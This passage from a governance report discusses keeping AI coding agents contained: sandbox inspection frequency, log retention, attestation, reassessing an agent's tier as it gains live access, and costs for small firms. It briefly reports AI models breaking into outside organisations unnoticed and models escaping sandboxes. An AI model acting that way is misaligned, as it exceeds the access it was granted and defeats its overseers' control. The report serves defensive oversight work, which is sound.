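| **Incident reports** | That a control failed in practice | Failures that nobody noticed or reported |
| **Reassessment after changes** | Whether the tier still fits the new setting | Changes that nobody declares |

The value of inspections depends on how often they happen. Suppose staff make 20 changes a year to a sandbox, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of accidentally opening a route to the internet. That averages one opening every five years. If inspectors find every opening, each lasts on average about half the time between inspections. The last column uses the hypothetical model from earlier, which gets through a closed boundary once in 1,000 attempts.

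| Inspections | Share of time open | Containment credit |
|---|---|---|
| **Once a year** | 10% | About 10 |
| **Once a month** | 0.8% | About 110 |
| **Once a day** | 0.03% | About 790 |

A good barrier audited only once a year would thus lose almost all its protective value. People can't inspect every sandbox daily, but a program can try to reach an outside address before each run and block the agent from starting if the connection succeeds. This test would catch an open connection, but not an unknown flaw like the one in OpenAI's package service.

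Logs help people reconstruct events only if they still exist. Anthropic discovered its fourth incident about seven months after it happened. A company that kept logs only for the six months required by the AI Act might have deleted the evidence by then. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, warns that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover the relevant AI systems, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the records. An auditor should therefore ask staff to find the log of a particular run rather than show the policy.

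Technical attestation can give a developer some assurance without a visit. A security chip takes a digital fingerprint of the software a computer loads at startup and signs it with a key that stays on the chip. The developer could compare this fingerprint with that of an approved sandbox and refuse to serve the model if they differ. But a match wouldn't reveal a password someone added after startup, or an open connection on another machine. OpenAI had validated the sandboxes in the Hugging Face incident, so attestation could have confirmed that the approved design was running without revealing that the design was flawed.

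Incident reports come from real failures, so they can help correct optimistic estimates. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists automated monitoring, staff, users, regulators and the press among the ways the company may learn of an incident. Several of these depend on an outsider noticing first, but two organisations that Anthropic's models had broken into hadn't noticed anything. A low number of reports is therefore weak evidence that an environment is secure.

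An automatic check before each run, combined with live monitoring, probably gives a sealed sandbox the best protection for the cost. Attestation is more useful when a developer has to rely on someone else's computers. None of these methods works well unless the company keeps an accurate list of what the agent is supposed to reach, because without one a checker has nothing to compare the real environment with.

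### The coding agent moves to live systems

The shop will probably move its coding agent from a sealed sandbox to live systems gradually. The agent does well, so staff give it access to software packages, then to real bug reports, and eventually to the release system. Each request for access is reasonable, and each person sees only one of them. The shop should reconsider the agent's tier after any of the following changes.

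| Change | Why the old tier may no longer fit | Who would probably notice first |
|---|---|---|
| **A stronger model replaces the old one** | The barriers have been tested only against the old model | The developer, or the shop if it controls which version it uses |
| **An engineer permits a new site** | Data may leave, and strangers' text may enter | The engineer |
| **Customers' bug reports go straight to the agent** | Outsiders can give it instructions | The support team, which may not see a security issue |
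| **The agent gets a key to the release system** | Its mistakes can reach customers within minutes | Whoever issues the key |
| **The agent can read the customer database** | It can leak personal data | The database administrator |
| **A manager drops the review of small repairs** | Flawed repairs can go live unseen | The reviewers |
| **The live monitoring stops working** | Nobody can stop the agent in time | Perhaps nobody, unless missing data triggers an alarm |

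The developer would probably notice only the first change. The rest happen inside the shop, across several teams, so the shop needs one person responsible for the agent's tier, and the teams have to report changes to that person.

The release system could issue keys that expire after 30 days and renew them only if the agent's tier has been approved for live access. This would be safer than relying on people to remember to reassess the agent, because the agent would lose access if nobody did. An engineer could still lend the agent a personal key, so the shop should also search the agent's environment for credentials that aren't on its list.

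Some changes don't need a full review. Another bug of the same kind doesn't affect the tier, and a security update to the sandbox requires only a new test of the barrier. If every small edit triggered a review, staff would soon approve the forms as automatically as users approve an agent's permission requests.

When OpenAI accepts a risk under its framework, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold. The shop could use the same idea to decide which changes need a check. It could write that its sandbox tier is valid only while the agent has no network connection, no live credentials and no input from customers, and while a person reviews every repair. Anyone about to change one of these conditions would then know to ask first.

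### The burden on smaller firms

Checks like these could favour large companies. After its reviews in spring 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, which is more people than many of its customers employ. If a monitoring and testing programme costs $50,000 a year, a company with 500 agents pays $100 per agent, while a small firm with two pays $25,000.

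EU lawmakers have accepted part of this objection. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, acknowledges that compliance has been a heavier burden than expected. It extends some of the relief for small businesses to companies that have just outgrown that category. It also changes the duty to ensure that staff understand AI into a duty to support their learning, partly because the original rule was especially burdensome for smaller firms.

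A small company can choose a deployment environment that needs little checking. A shop that keeps its agent in a sealed sandbox has no live credentials to track and no outside connections to review. It can also rent the sandbox from a provider that spreads the cost of testing over thousands of customers. The amended Act allows the EU's AI Office to publish free model contract terms for suppliers of high-risk systems. Similar terms for other agents would spare small firms negotiating who has to report a change. The shop would still have to check its own passwords and permissions, but it has far fewer of them than a bank.

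This reply works less well for small, independent organisations that test advanced models. They need versions of those models with reduced safeguards, and a long trial escape with live monitoring may cost a team of five almost as much as a team of 500. If only large testers can afford Anthropic's practices, fewer outsiders will examine the most capable models. Developers could lend smaller testers a sandbox that is already set up and checked, but the testers would then depend on the company whose model they are examining.
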